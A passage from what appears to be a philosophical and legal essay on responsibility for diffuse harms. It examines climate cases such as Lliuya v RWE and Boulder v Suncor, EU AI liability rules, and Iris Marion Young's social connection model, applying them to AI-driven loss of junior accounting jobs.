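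Cities and counties in California brought public nuisance claims against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. Three of the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But in 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma overturned a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it did not think public nuisance covered the making, marketing and selling of lawful products.

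Information pollution fits this claim better than job losses do. A state could argue that people share an interest in being able to find reliable information, and that a publisher of 10,000 unchecked articles is interfering with it. The court would have to recognise a new kind of public right, and it might well refuse. The claim is even harder to make for job openings, because each graduate wants a job for themselves, and private interests do not become a public right just because many people hold them.

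### Paying for a share

Proportional liability goes further than either device, because it makes a defendant pay for only part of a harm. Suppose 100 graduates cannot find accounting jobs, AI is the reason in 40 cases, and nobody can tell which 40. Each graduate has a 40% chance of being one of them, so all 100 would lose under the "more likely than not" test. If AI were the reason in 60 cases, all 100 would win, and the defendants would pay for 40 losses they did not cause. Giving every graduate 40% of their loss in the first case and 60% in the second would make the total correct, though some of the money would still go to people whom AI had not harmed.

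Britain's highest court adopted a version of proportional liability in *Barker v Corus* (2006), a case about workers who had breathed asbestos at several employers and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer. It made each employer liable only for its share of the risk. Within months, Parliament reversed the decision for that disease, so that victims could again recover full damages from any one employer. Under proportional liability, victims can lose the shares owed by defendants that have gone bankrupt.

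Climate change has given courts a much harder test, since almost everyone contributes to it and most of the contributions are legal.

### The farmer and the power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya is a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz, a city in the Peruvian Andes. Lake Palcacocha, above the city, collects glacial meltwater behind a natural dam of rubble. In 1941 the dam broke, and the flood killed several thousand people. The lake held between 10 and 12 million cubic metres of water in the late 1930s and more than 17 million in 2009, according to the judgment, OLG Hamm (2025).

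In 2015 Lliuya sued RWE, a German energy company whose power stations have burned a great deal of coal. He asked it to pay a share of the cost of making his house safe, equal to RWE's share of the world's emissions. According to Baker McKenzie, the work would cost around €3.5 million, of which he wanted about €17,000.

He relied on a rule in the German Civil Code that lets an owner demand that anyone interfering with their property stop or remove the interference. If the owner does the work instead, the other party may have to reimburse the cost. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness, and Cornerstone Barristers' *Principle of Corporate Climate Responsibility for Climate Damages Established* points out that the court never needed to ask whether RWE had breached a duty of care.

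The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. It reasoned that the danger of a flood would exist even if RWE had emitted nothing. It added that everyone's emissions mix in the atmosphere, so nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular emitter, and that even a large emitter's share is too small to matter. This is the inefficacy argument from the previous section, applied to a power company.

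The higher regional court in Hamm disagreed. It let the case continue in 2017, visited Huaraz in 2022 and gave its judgment on 28 May 2025. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* describes how the court dealt with RWE's main defences.

The Hamm judges accepted that a contribution can be a cause even if it has its effect only in combination with others. Lliuya had argued that if RWE had emitted less, the glacier would have melted a little less and the danger would be slightly smaller. The Essen court had asked whether the danger would disappear without RWE. When the claimant wants only a share of the cost, it is better to ask whether the danger would be smaller.

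RWE also argued that 0.38% of the world's industrial emissions was too little to count. The judges replied that they had to compare this with other emitters' shares, and few companies have emitted more. One study ranks RWE 42nd among the world's largest carbon producers. *Haftung für globale Emissionen* (2025), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, adds that the ruling does not make ordinary motorists liable, because only emissions significant on a world scale count.

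It also did not matter that RWE's power stations were legal. OLG Hamm's *Rechtsprechungsübersicht* (2025), the court's own summary, explains that the result has to be unlawful, not the act that produced it, so a German permit to burn coal does not oblige a house owner in Peru to put up with a flood. The court also decided that RWE could have known from the mid-1960s that burning coal might melt glaciers, because it expects a company of that size to keep up with research.

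Lliuya lost because his house was not in enough danger. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at about 1%. His side wanted to multiply that by two to four to allow for further warming. The judges thought the experts had already taken warming into account, and said even the higher figure would be below 5% and therefore too low.

### Why some reports give 0.47%

Lliuya's original claim put RWE's share of carbon dioxide emissions from 1965 to 2010 at 0.47%. By the time of the judgment, the figure was 0.38%. Columbia Law School attributes the change to a fall in RWE's share during the ten years of the case. A company's share of cumulative emissions can fall, even though its own total cannot, if the rest of the world emits faster. The two figures may also cover different periods, since Columbia Law School describes the later one as a share of emissions since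 the Industrial Revolution. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* reports that Lliuya's lawyer treated the difference of 0.09 percentage points as settled.

The €17,000 figure stayed the same when RWE's share of emissions was revised from 0.47% to 0.38%. At 0.47%, RWE's part of €3.5 million is €16,450, and at 0.38% it is €13,300, so reports that pair €17,000 with 0.38% are probably combining the old sum with the new share. The share also depends on which emissions are counted, because the parliamentary researchers put it at 0.38% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions but 0.24% of all carbon dioxide emissions.

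### How far the ruling reaches

The court's remarks about liability do not bind other courts because they were not necessary to its decision, as Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) explains. Higher courts in Munich and Stuttgart have rejected climate claims because the companies had broken no law. The Hamm judges also accepted the causal argument only as a legal possibility. RWE stresses in *OLG Hamm weist Berufung des peruanischen Klägers als unbegründet zurück* (2025) that the judges had no reason to examine whether its emissions had actually caused the danger, because the flood risk was low. In an English statement, RWE (2025) warned that such liability would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry.

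Even so, the reasoning removes two of the graduate's obstacles, because a contributor could owe something for lawful conduct and for a tiny fraction of the harm. But the rule protects property, and the graduate hasn't lost any. Most deployers would also escape liability when compared with other contributors, as the judges' reasoning requires. An accounting firm with forty staff is more like the motorist than like RWE. If any contribution to the loss of junior jobs stood out, it would probably be a large lab's.

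### Boulder's case against the oil companies

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil in 2018 for help with the costs of climate change. The Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* lists claims for nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment, conspiracy and breach of Colorado's consumer protection law.

Unlike Lliuya, Boulder accuses the companies of wrongdoing. Its lawyer told the US Supreme Court on 5 October 2026 that Boulder wanted to hold them accountable for allegedly misleading the public about their part in global warming, not to stop them producing oil. If the allegation is true, the companies' conduct was not an ordinary, permissible contribution, and the case is closer to those that liability handles well.

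The main question in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) is whether federal law rules out state-law claims over the effects of emissions that cross state and national borders. The Court is not deciding whether the companies being sued misled anyone. The companies argue that the Clean Air Act leaves emissions to the federal government. Colorado's highest court rejected that argument in 2025, reasoning that Boulder wanted compensation and was not trying to regulate emissions. The justices must also decide whether they have jurisdiction to hear the case yet.

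Much of the argument was about how far such lawsuits could spread. Whitehurst and Daly (2026), in *Supreme Court weighs local governments' climate change lawsuits against oil and gas*, report that Chief Justice John Roberts expected a municipality in every state to sue if Boulder won. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought any manufacturer could become a defendant. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case with earlier ones against tobacco companies and opioid makers and called it "Chapter 3". The companies' lawyer answered that it was "a different book", because the harms are spread worldwide.

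Whitehurst and Daly describe the key justices as wary but torn, while Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) reports that a majority seemed sceptical of Boulder's case. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns oil stock, is not taking part, so the court could split evenly. A tie would leave the Colorado decision in place. The justices had not ruled by early December 2026, and CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?* (2026) predicts a decision before the summer of 2027.

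If Boulder wins, the case can move towards trial, where Boulder will still have to prove causation. If the companies win, dozens of similar lawsuits could end. Either way, the ruling will have little direct bearing on AI, because it depends on a federal law about air pollution. Kavanaugh's worry would still apply to AI, because a state that could sue an AI lab for its share of lost traineeships could sue the makers of spreadsheets for the same reason.

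### What a similar claim about AI would need

Lliuya could name a percentage because researchers can divide one emitter's tonnes of carbon dioxide by the total. This works because a tonne from a German power station warms the planet as much as a tonne from anywhere else.

AI has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide for dividing up responsibility. Suppose one lab produces 60% of all AI-written text, most of it computer code, while another produces 5%, all of it for a program that replaces accounting trainees. If they paid by volume of text, the first lab would owe twelve times as much as the second. If they paid by the amount of trainees' work their models did, the second might owe more. Measuring the text more accurately would not settle which basis is right. A tonne of carbon dioxide also always adds to warming, whereas the same model can leave one graduate without a job and teach another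 enough to get one.

Someone would also have to decide who in the supply chain is liable. RWE burned the coal itself, while Boulder is suing companies that sold fuel for others to burn. Labs are more like the fuel companies, and the accounting firm is more like RWE. If the lab and the firm each had to pay in full for the same missing traineeship, the graduate would get the money twice.

Attribution is the science of linking causes to effects. Columbia Law School distinguishes three kinds in climate cases. Warming attribution shows how much people have heated the planet. Source attribution assigns each emitter its share of the emissions. Impact attribution connects the warming to a particular harm, such as a melting glacier.

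For jobs, the equivalent of the first would be a reliable estimate of how many openings AI has removed, which the payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot yet provide. Labs' usage data might one day provide a version of the second, if people could agree on a unit. The third looks hardest, because a glacier is in one place and scientists can model how it melts, but a graduate may be out of work because of bad luck, where they live, or how they interview.

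The web is an easier case in some respects. Pages can be counted, and labs could mark their models' output so others could tell which lab it came from. But Dolezal and colleagues found no clear rise in false statements, so a claimant would have trouble showing what damage to divide.

### European rules on liability for AI

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The withdrawal made little difference to the graduate, because the directive would still have required claimants to show that somebody was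 at fault.

The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive covers three kinds of damage to individuals:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
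- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for work;
- the loss or corruption of data, unless people use the data for work.

A court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage when a case is so technical that the claimant would find proof excessively difficult. That could help someone injured by a faulty medical chatbot. It would not help the graduate, because the directive's preamble says that pure economic loss does not trigger liability. The preamble also says that information is not a product, which would be a problem for the rabbit owner.

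### Grading responsibility along the development chain

Hilbert is more optimistic about existing law, arguing that an unpredictable system leaves no responsibility gap because people made deliberate choices at every stage before its output. People decided what the system should optimise, picked the training data, put it into a product, chose the safeguards, and typed the prompt. They also decide whether to watch for harm afterwards and correct it.

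How responsible each party is depends on how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert compares a model to a die. The maker of a die with only one face knows how it will land. The maker of a fair six-sided die cannot predict the roll but still chose the possible results, and is answerable for selling the die if one of them is dangerous. A clear warning can move some of the responsibility to whoever rolls it.

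A court would then ask whether each party made the relevant choice, whether that choice caused a harm the party could have foreseen, and what share of the responsibility the party bears. If a user gets dangerous medical advice, for example, the lab whose model tends to invent facts could share responsibility with the company that offered the model as a health service.

This is convincing because it keeps a company from escaping blame merely because its model is unpredictable, and it gives a court a way to deal with a lab and a deployer who blame each other. It also gives weight to rare harms. Hilbert calculates that if 0.07% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, that is 630,000 people.

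The accounting case shows where blame-based liability stops working. Intention and foreseeability are both easy to establish. The lab advertised its model as able to do routine office work, and the partners bought it to avoid hiring trainees. On Hilbert's scale, both should bear a good deal of responsibility. But Hilbert assumes a harm that the law recognises and asks who should answer for it, and it is unclear what that harm would be here. For systems whose behaviour nobody planned, one test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, but a bookkeeping program could have spared the trainees' jobs only by doing less of the work.

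The layers also form a single chain from a lab to a user, whereas the loss of junior jobs comes from thousands of such chains together. One could use Hilbert's questions to divide responsibility between this firm and its supplier, but not to work out how much this firm's purchase contributed compared with everybody else's.

Hilbert recognises that current law lacks an adequate way to divide responsibility among many parties and looks to other fields for solutions. One is the American superfund system for polluted land. Several states have since used it as a model for laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage. Another is the vaccine injury compensation fund, which is financed by a tax on every dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

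A similar fund for AI could support displaced workers without anyone having to trace a missing job to a firm or a lab, which would make it easier to run than a lawsuit. But a lab would pay into it because it sold AI, whether or not it had done anything wrong, and the graduate would receive help without a judgment against anyone.

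## Duties that come from taking part in an unjust process

If nobody has done anything wrong, it is unclear why anyone in particular should have to propose a compensation fund for AI, campaign for it or pay into it. Iris Marion Young thought such work falls to everyone who takes part in the process that produces the harm. She developed this view in lectures and articles from 2003 onwards, and in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), which she left unfinished when she died, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

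### Sandy's search for an apartment

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. She has to move because a developer has bought her run-down building in the city and plans to turn it into condominiums. She already commutes more than three hours a day and would like to live nearer work, but the few apartments near the mall are too expensive, and most of the suburban ones she could afford are on the other side of the city. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from work, having put her savings into a down payment on a car. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, which she doesn't have, and she and her children may soon be homeless.

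Nobody in the story mistreats Sandy. One letting agent even goes out of his way to arrange viewings for her. Her new landlord asks for the same deposit as most others. The story also involves, less directly, young professionals who want to live in the city centre, investors who back the developers, and planners who decided long ago where the roads and railways would go. They all have ordinary reasons for what they do.

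Young's argument from cases like this one can be set out in six steps:

1. Sandy, and others in her position, suffer an injustice and not just bad luck.
2. Many people produce this injustice by acting lawfully and normally, and nobody can trace it to any one of them.
3. The liability model holds people responsible only for harms that we can trace to them.
4. So the liability model leaves at least part of the injustice with nobody responsible for it.
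5. People who pursue their own aims within a system of cooperation and competition expect fair terms from it, and owe fair terms to the others in it.
6. So everyone who contributes to the processes that produce the injustice shares a responsibility to change them.

Young calls Sandy's housing trouble an injustice because it isn't her fault and, unlike a lightning strike, it was predictable. Sandy has a steady job, looks after her children and keeps to the rules. But a city with a healthy property market and little non-profit housing will regularly leave some people without a decent home they can afford.

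Structural injustice is unjust disadvantage that many people produce by acting within accepted rules. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Young describes it as social processes that systematically threaten large categories of people with domination or the loss of the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people power or abundance.

Not every loss fits that description. A graduate who fails to get into accounting but finds a decent job elsewhere has lost something without facing a threat of this kind. The description would fit much better if many occupations closed to beginners at once and people had no savings or insurance to pay for retraining, but the job figures so far don't show that this has happened. Anyone who thinks the rules of competition are fair can therefore reject the argument at its first step. Applying it to the graduates thus depends on the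 earlier complaints about unfair taxes and weak social insurance.

The fifth step is to explain why an affluent home buyer owes Sandy anything. Young rejects two other explanations. As she reads John Rawls and David Miller, they hold that people owe justice only to members of their own political community. She thinks this gives too much weight to historically arbitrary borders. Peter Singer and Peter Unger hold that people have the same duties to everyone and must relieve suffering wherever they can. She thinks this ignores the special claims that come from people's relationships.

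Young draws instead on Onora O'Neill, who argues that when we rely on other people, we commit ourselves in practice to treating them as people to whom we have obligations. The home buyer relies on builders, lenders and shop clerks like Sandy, and would complain if they cheated. The buyer would be inconsistent to expect fair terms from these people without caring whether they get fair terms themselves.

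A critic could accept all of this and still say the buyer has done enough by paying the price and obeying the law, because reforming the housing market is the government's job. Young agrees that governments are often the most effective means of reform, but thinks their policies usually need active public support to work. McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, also argues that justice is not only the state's business, and that individuals should take part in global civil society. These are good reasons for the buyer to put pressure on the government, but they don't show that the buyer must do anything about Sandy's deposit.

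### How the duty differs from liability

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2006), a longer version of the 2005 article, lists five features that separate Young's social connection model from the liability model.

| | Liability model | Social connection model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is responsible | Particular agents, and finding them usually clears everyone else | Everyone who contributes, even if some of them are also guilty of crimes |
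| What is wrong | Somebody departed from normal, acceptable conduct | The normal conduct and rules may themselves be unacceptable |
| Direction in time | Mainly backward, to punish or compensate for a finished event | Mainly forward, to change a process that is still going on |
| How people hold it | Each liable agent answers for its own act | Each person has a share that nobody can measure separately |
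| How people discharge it | By paying compensation or accepting punishment | Only by acting together with others |

Young wants to keep the liability model for the cases it fits. Landlords who neglect their buildings and banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods deserve blame and punishment. But the city would still have a housing shortage even if a court punished them all.

The idea of shared responsibility comes from the philosopher Larry May. It belongs to each person individually, unlike the collective responsibility of a corporation, so nobody in Sandy's city can leave it to "the city".

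The 2003 lecture also stresses that people can choose how to meet the responsibility. One of Sandy's neighbours might campaign for a bus route, another for a limit on deposits. The neighbours owe an effort to change the process, not compensation to Sandy, who could be homeless long before any reform passes. Similarly, the graduates who missed out this year might get nothing from a successful campaign to reopen junior posts. Immediate help has to come from something else, such as social insurance or a general duty to help those in need.

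### Who should do what

Telling people that they all share a responsibility gives them little idea of what to do. In the lecture, Young offered four guides for deciding: connection, power, privilege and interest. Everyone who shares the responsibility is already connected to the injustice, and her later list replaces connection with collective ability.

- *Power* is influence over the process. Officials who decide on land use and executives of large property firms can change more than a tenant can. People who cannot work on every injustice should choose those where they have the most influence.
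- *Privilege* is a relative advantage that someone gets from the process. An affluent home buyer may have little power over housing policy, but can adapt to fairer rules without serious hardship, and for that reason owes more.
- *Interest* is what someone stands to gain or lose from change. Sandy has a strong interest in reform and knows things about the search for a home that planners may not.
- *Collective ability* is access to a group that can already act together. Members of a tenants' union, a church or a professional association can use its meetings, funds and contacts without having to build an organisation first.

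These guides often conflict. The people with the most power over housing frequently gain from keeping it scarce, so they have the least interest in reform. Young says less powerful people should then put pressure on them. She gives no way to calculate how much time or money anyone owes, and it is hard to see how she could, since nobody can measure how much each person contributes to the injustice.

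### Structural injustice and AI

Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, apply Young's approach to a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Himmelreich and Lim draw on a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected and would have made up more than 46% without the bias.

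The program predicted costs accurately. Himmelreich and Lim look for the problem in the reasons costs differ, such as doctors' assumptions, the distance to hospitals and patients' distrust of medicine. They argue that a company that only added up harms and benefits, or checked a list of its values, could easily overlook these causes. Still, part of the harm can be traced to the decision to use cost as the measure when a better one was available, and it may be fair to blame the developer for that part. But a better measure would not change doctors' assumptions or the distance to hospitals, and Young's model is more useful for those problems. The accounting graduates' case has no equivalent of the badly chosen measure.

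Himmelreich and Lim argue that people can be responsible without being to blame. In their example, someone accidentally spills water on another person's laptop and ought to pay for the repair. The example is convincing, but everyone knows who spilled the water, and strict liability, which makes people pay for damage they caused without fault, already covers such cases. The example doesn't show that people can owe something for a harm that nobody can trace to them, so Himmelreich and Lim still need Young's argument about taking part in an unjust process. They add that people who contribute more, or have more power to change things, may owe more, and that some of them may also deserve blame.

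*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) combines Young's model with the work of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Apel thought that people who communicate with one another share a responsibility to discover problems, get them discussed and make sure somebody is assigned to solve them. Because AI changes so quickly, Buddeberg infers a shared duty to keep discussing the norms that govern it. For example, the payroll taxes that favour software over trainees would need to be justified again.

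Apel's idea is useful in the graduates' case, because no agency is assigned to notice jobs that firms never advertised. But people could discuss the problem for years without solving it. Buddeberg also recognises that the largest technology companies increasingly control the platforms on which the public would discuss those companies. The reply is that a duty to resist injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success, and that collective action can at least keep the injustice from growing. This is a fair defence of continuing to argue when success is unlikely. If success were impossible, though, Nefsky's point about the machine that fills the cart whatever anyone does would still apply.

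Buddeberg's main text describes the EU's AI Liability Directive as adopted, but the Commission only proposed it, as Buddeberg acknowledges in a footnote. European law is therefore less complete than the main text suggests, which, if anything, is more reason to keep examining it.

### Whether taking part is what matters

In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr reads Young as saying that people have this forward-looking responsibility if they take part in an unjust process, and only if they do. Gunnemyr rejects both claims.

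People who campaign against the trade in rhino horn do not usually buy any, yet they think they have a responsibility to oppose it. McKeown suggests that the global economy connects everybody to the injustices within it. Gunnemyr finds it odd that buying bread at a local supermarket could make someone responsible for forced labour on another continent. He also describes a case that McKeown's suggestion does not cover, in which a community of scientists has lived for years without any contact with the world economy. The scientists find a way to greatly improve conditions for garment workers without much burden on anyone. Surely they ought to share it, even though they have never bought any clothes.

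Young could reply that the scientists have a duty to help people in need rather than a duty of justice. People may usually refuse to help a stranger if helping would require a great sacrifice, but what they would lose by giving up an unfair advantage is a much weaker excuse for keeping it. Someone who gains from cheap labour may therefore owe the workers more than the scientists do.

Gunnemyr's subtler objection is that all four of Young's guides concern what people are able to do, and it is unclear why ability should matter so much in deciding what each person should do but be irrelevant to who has the duty in the first place. One possible answer is that ability can affect the size of a person's share of a duty without giving them a share. If three sisters share a duty to look after their elderly father, the richest may have to pay the most, but a rich neighbour does not acquire a share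 of that duty by being rich.

Gunnemyr is more convincing about people who take part but cannot reasonably be expected to act. A garment worker may know that joining a union would cost her the income her family lives on. Young children take part by wearing clothes from the same factories, but they can't be expected to act either. Young would say that people can choose how to meet their responsibility, and perhaps when, but some will never get a real opportunity. Gunnemyr considers a weaker principle, that taking part gives people a strong reason to act only if they have a reasonable opportunity, and that other duties can outweigh this reason. This keeps most of what Young wanted, and she would have been right to accept it.

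### Blame for doing nothing

Suppose a homeowner in Sandy's city understands how the housing market works, has free evenings and does nothing to change it for twenty years. Young says that people who take no action "can and should be criticized", but not blamed for the injustice. Martha Nussbaum objects in her foreword to Young's book that someone who fails to take up a responsibility is guilty of that failure once the time for action has passed. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, similarly complain that Young's judgements of people's behaviour are inconsistent over time.

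In *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, Smyth (2021) defends Young against the charge of inconsistency. The sentence "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday, without contradiction. Young's kind of responsibility could likewise always refer to what people should do from now on. But then the homeowner would have nothing to answer for after twenty years of inaction, which is hard to believe.

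Gunnemyr suggests a better reply, which is to concede Nussbaum's point. A new chief executive has to deal with financial trouble that began under someone else, and the shareholders can blame the newcomer for ignoring it, though not for the trouble itself. The homeowner can likewise be to blame for neglecting a responsibility that did not come from any past wrong, as on van de Poel's account.

Because people have discretion over how to meet this responsibility, it is harder to say when they begin to neglect it. Gunnemyr compares the responsibility Young describes with a parent's responsibility to see that a child learns to swim. The parent can choose the pool, the teacher and the year, but will have failed if the child grows up without any lessons. Similarly, a homeowner can miss one housing meeting without neglecting their responsibility, but missing every opportunity for twenty years is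 strong evidence of neglect.

Herrmann (2026), in *Liability, commitment and moral responsibility*, describes a milder kind of criticism proposed by the philosopher Robin Zheng. Summative criticism, like a final mark, records whether someone met a standard. Formative criticism, like comments on a draft, helps someone improve. Zheng would use only the formative kind for structural injustice. That seems right for people who are trying and doing it badly, but the homeowner has received such criticism for twenty years and hasn't started trying.

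### Guilt, pride and motivation

Smyth thinks Young's idea is consistent but doubts that human beings could live by it. Suppose somebody tells a few kind homeowners that they contribute to Sandy's trouble but that nobody is blaming them. They will probably feel guilty anyway. Smyth asks what would make them act if they did not. Compassion might, but people who care about Sandy will also regret having done nothing for her. Smyth cites a study in which nurses more prone to guilt over other people's suffering were more vulnerable to burnout. Young's model also seems to leave no room for pride in a successful campaign, because she wants us to look back to understand the injustice, not to praise or blame anyone.

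Young's main practical objection, however, is to accusation. People who feel accused tend to make excuses or accuse someone else, which makes them less likely to work together. A tenants' group can avoid accusing people in its leaflets without telling anybody what to feel, and it can celebrate if it wins. Smyth is right that Young goes too far when she seems to rule out all praise and blame for the past. Once Young accepts Nussbaum's point, guilt has a place too, since the homeowners can feel guilty about having ignored the problem without feeling guilty about having bought a house.

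Smyth prefers to talk about reasons, especially reasons of integrity, rather than responsibility. Many people cannot bear to be part of something terrible, even if it would continue without them. This explains why some people give up products even when their purchases make no noticeable difference. But integrity can also lead people to withdraw when they would do more good by organising. For example, a homeowner who sells up and moves to the country no longer takes part in the city's housing market, but the move doesn't help Sandy find somewhere to live.

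### The powerful and the people harmed

McKeown distinguishes three types of structural injustice. It is pure when nobody intends it and nobody can correct it, avoidable when powerful agents could correct it but don't, and deliberate when powerful agents keep it going because they gain from it. According to Herrmann, McKeown's examples are climate change for the pure type, homelessness for the avoidable type and sweatshop conditions for the deliberate type.

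This classification is awkward for Young, because her main example is about homelessness. A city or national government could build cheaper housing or limit rental deposits. If it knows about people like Sandy and does neither, it is at fault, even if no landlord or buyer is. Telling everyone that they share the responsibility could make such a government seem less at fault than it is.

Young never says that everyone is equally responsible. She uses power as one of her guides, and she says that American governments have no excuse for failing to enforce labour standards. But in the lecture she writes that none of the many people and organisations whose acts add up to the housing shortage ought to be blamed for it, and McKeown's distinction shows that she rules out blame too quickly. Before asking people to share a duty, we should check whether somebody could have prevented the injustice or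 is deliberately prolonging it. Even climate change is partly deliberate if Boulder's allegations against the oil companies are true.

Unlike a government, the accounting firm could not restore the profession's junior posts by itself. If a government knew that displaced workers could not pay for retraining, could afford to provide it and still refused, their hardship would be avoidable. If a software company lobbied to keep a tax advantage over human labour because it profited from the displacement, part of the hardship would be deliberate. Blame would be appropriate in both cases, in addition to any shared duty.

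Carol Gould makes the opposite complaint, that Young asks too much of the people who suffer. Sandy takes part in the housing market like everybody else, so she shares the responsibility to change it, and her strong interest in reform seems to increase her share. Likewise, a bookkeeper who lost her job to AI and now works in a warehouse would be partly responsible for reforming the labour market. Young replies that victims know most about what they suffer, and that outsiders who act without them may do damage. Buddeberg also wants workers at the centre of resistance to injustice in the AI industry. This follows *Feeding the Machine* (2024), in which Muldoon, Graham and Cant argue that if workers do not resist, no one else will.

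Displaced workers' knowledge is a good reason to give them a large say in any remedy, but not to criticise the bookkeeper for missing a meeting. On Gunnemyr's weaker principle, people with no reasonable opportunity to act have no duty to do so, and exhausted people will often lack that opportunity. A union official with paid time for campaigning has it, even if the official has also lost a job to AI.

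Young's appeal to victims' knowledge also runs into difficulty when the harm is jobs that were never created. A laid-off bookkeeper knows what happened and may know others in the same position, but the two graduates do not know that they have lost anything, or who else has. A professional body or a statistics office would have to discover the loss before they could organise.

### Causing, benefiting and being able to help

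Gunnemyr thinks taking part in an injustice seems important only because people who take part usually meet some other condition, which might be the real source of their duty. They may have caused the injustice, been at fault for it, benefited from it, been able to put it right, or belonged to the same community as its victims.

How many people cause a harm depends on what counts as a cause. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré reserve the word for conditions that stand out, perhaps because they are unusual or deliberate. On their view, one ordinary shoe purchase does not cause bad conditions in a factory. On David Lewis's view, an act is a cause if it influences how or when the result comes about, even through a long series of steps, so the purchase probably counts. If the duty is based on causation, it could therefore fall on a few prominent companies or on nearly everyone. Fault is a stronger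 reason to hold someone responsible, but many diffuse harms involve little of it.

Daniel Butt defends a version of the benefit principle, which holds that people who gain from an injustice can owe something to its victims, even if they did not cause it. In the earlier example, a thousand clients each saved $40 when software replaced a trainee. If the loss was unjust and each client owed what they had gained, they would together owe $40,000, which equals the trainee's lost salary. Collecting $40 from each client through separate claims would be impractical, but a small tax on accounting services would have much the same effect. The principle does not settle whether the loss was unjust. If the competition was fair, the clients got a cheaper service and owe nothing.

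The ability principle assigns the duty to whoever can put things right without an unreasonable burden. It suits emergencies, because victims do not have to wait while others argue about the past. But it can require a capable outsider to repair damage that others caused and profited from. It may also discourage people from gaining new abilities, if each one brings another duty.

David Miller calls the duty to put a bad situation right "remedial responsibility". He holds that causation, fault, benefit, ability and community (including families, groups of colleagues and nations) can each connect people who need help with people who might owe it. One connection can be enough to make somebody responsible if no one else has a stronger one. When several parties have different connections, we have to weigh them, and Miller gives no formula for this. His account makes it less likely that victims will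 have nobody to turn to, but it offers little help to people who disagree about the weights.

### When the connections point to different parties

Suppose a chain of accounting firms buys AI and cancels 200 traineeships in one town. It then loses a price war and has almost no money left. A supermarket group that has never used AI saves $1 million a year because accounting has become cheaper. A wealthy college in another country, which has had no dealings with the town or its firms, could use its empty places to retrain all 200 people for $2 million. The local accountants' association, which the trainees had joined as student members, has little money and neither cut posts nor gained from the cuts. Assume that the trainees' loss is unjust because the rules left them without support.

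| Basis of the duty | Party with the strongest connection |
| --- | --- |
| Causing the loss | The accounting chain |
| Benefiting from it | The supermarket group |
| Being able to put it right | The college |
| Belonging to the same community | The accountants' association |

Young's model covers the chain, the supermarket group and probably the association, but not the college, which took no part. Under her model alone, the trainees would have a claim on three parties, none of which could teach them. But if we assigned duties by ability alone, the college would pay the whole $2 million while the supermarket group kept its savings.

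Under Miller's approach, the parties could divide the work. The trainees need help soon, so the college should offer the places. But the college has only a weak reason to bear the cost permanently, and the supermarket group could repay the college from two years of savings and be no worse off than before the cuts. The association could negotiate the arrangement and press for rules that would support the next group of trainees. The chain should contribute if it recovers.

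Someone who gives more weight to causing harm would want the chain to repay the supermarket group over the following decade. Someone who thinks that customers may keep whatever they save on a lawful purchase would want taxpayers to pay instead.

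## The environmental precedent: paying according to contribution

The four parties in that town could meet and decide who pays for 200 trainees, but thousands of accounting firms and their suppliers could not do the same for a whole country. Governments have faced this problem with pollution, which has too many contributors to negotiate with, and nobody can say whose smoke made which person ill. They have often charged contributors by a formula instead.

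Such charges are based on the polluter-pays principle, which holds that whoever causes pollution should bear its cost. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a narrow version in 1972, under which factories were to pay for the pollution controls that the authorities required, without state subsidies. Later versions also make polluters pay for the damage they cause, and the EU's treaties now include the principle.

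The "polluter pays" principle leaves open who counts as the polluter. When exhaust fumes add to smog, the driver, the carmaker and the oil company have all contributed. Lawmakers usually charge whoever is easy to find and able to reduce the pollution. Paying does not imply guilt, since a company can owe money for a lawful activity it carried out with care.

### Cleaning up contaminated land

In the 1940s and 1950s a chemical company buried about 20,000 tons of waste in an abandoned canal at Niagara Falls, New York. A school and houses were later built on and around the site, and by 1978 chemicals were seeping into basements. Congress responded in 1980 by passing the law known as Superfund.

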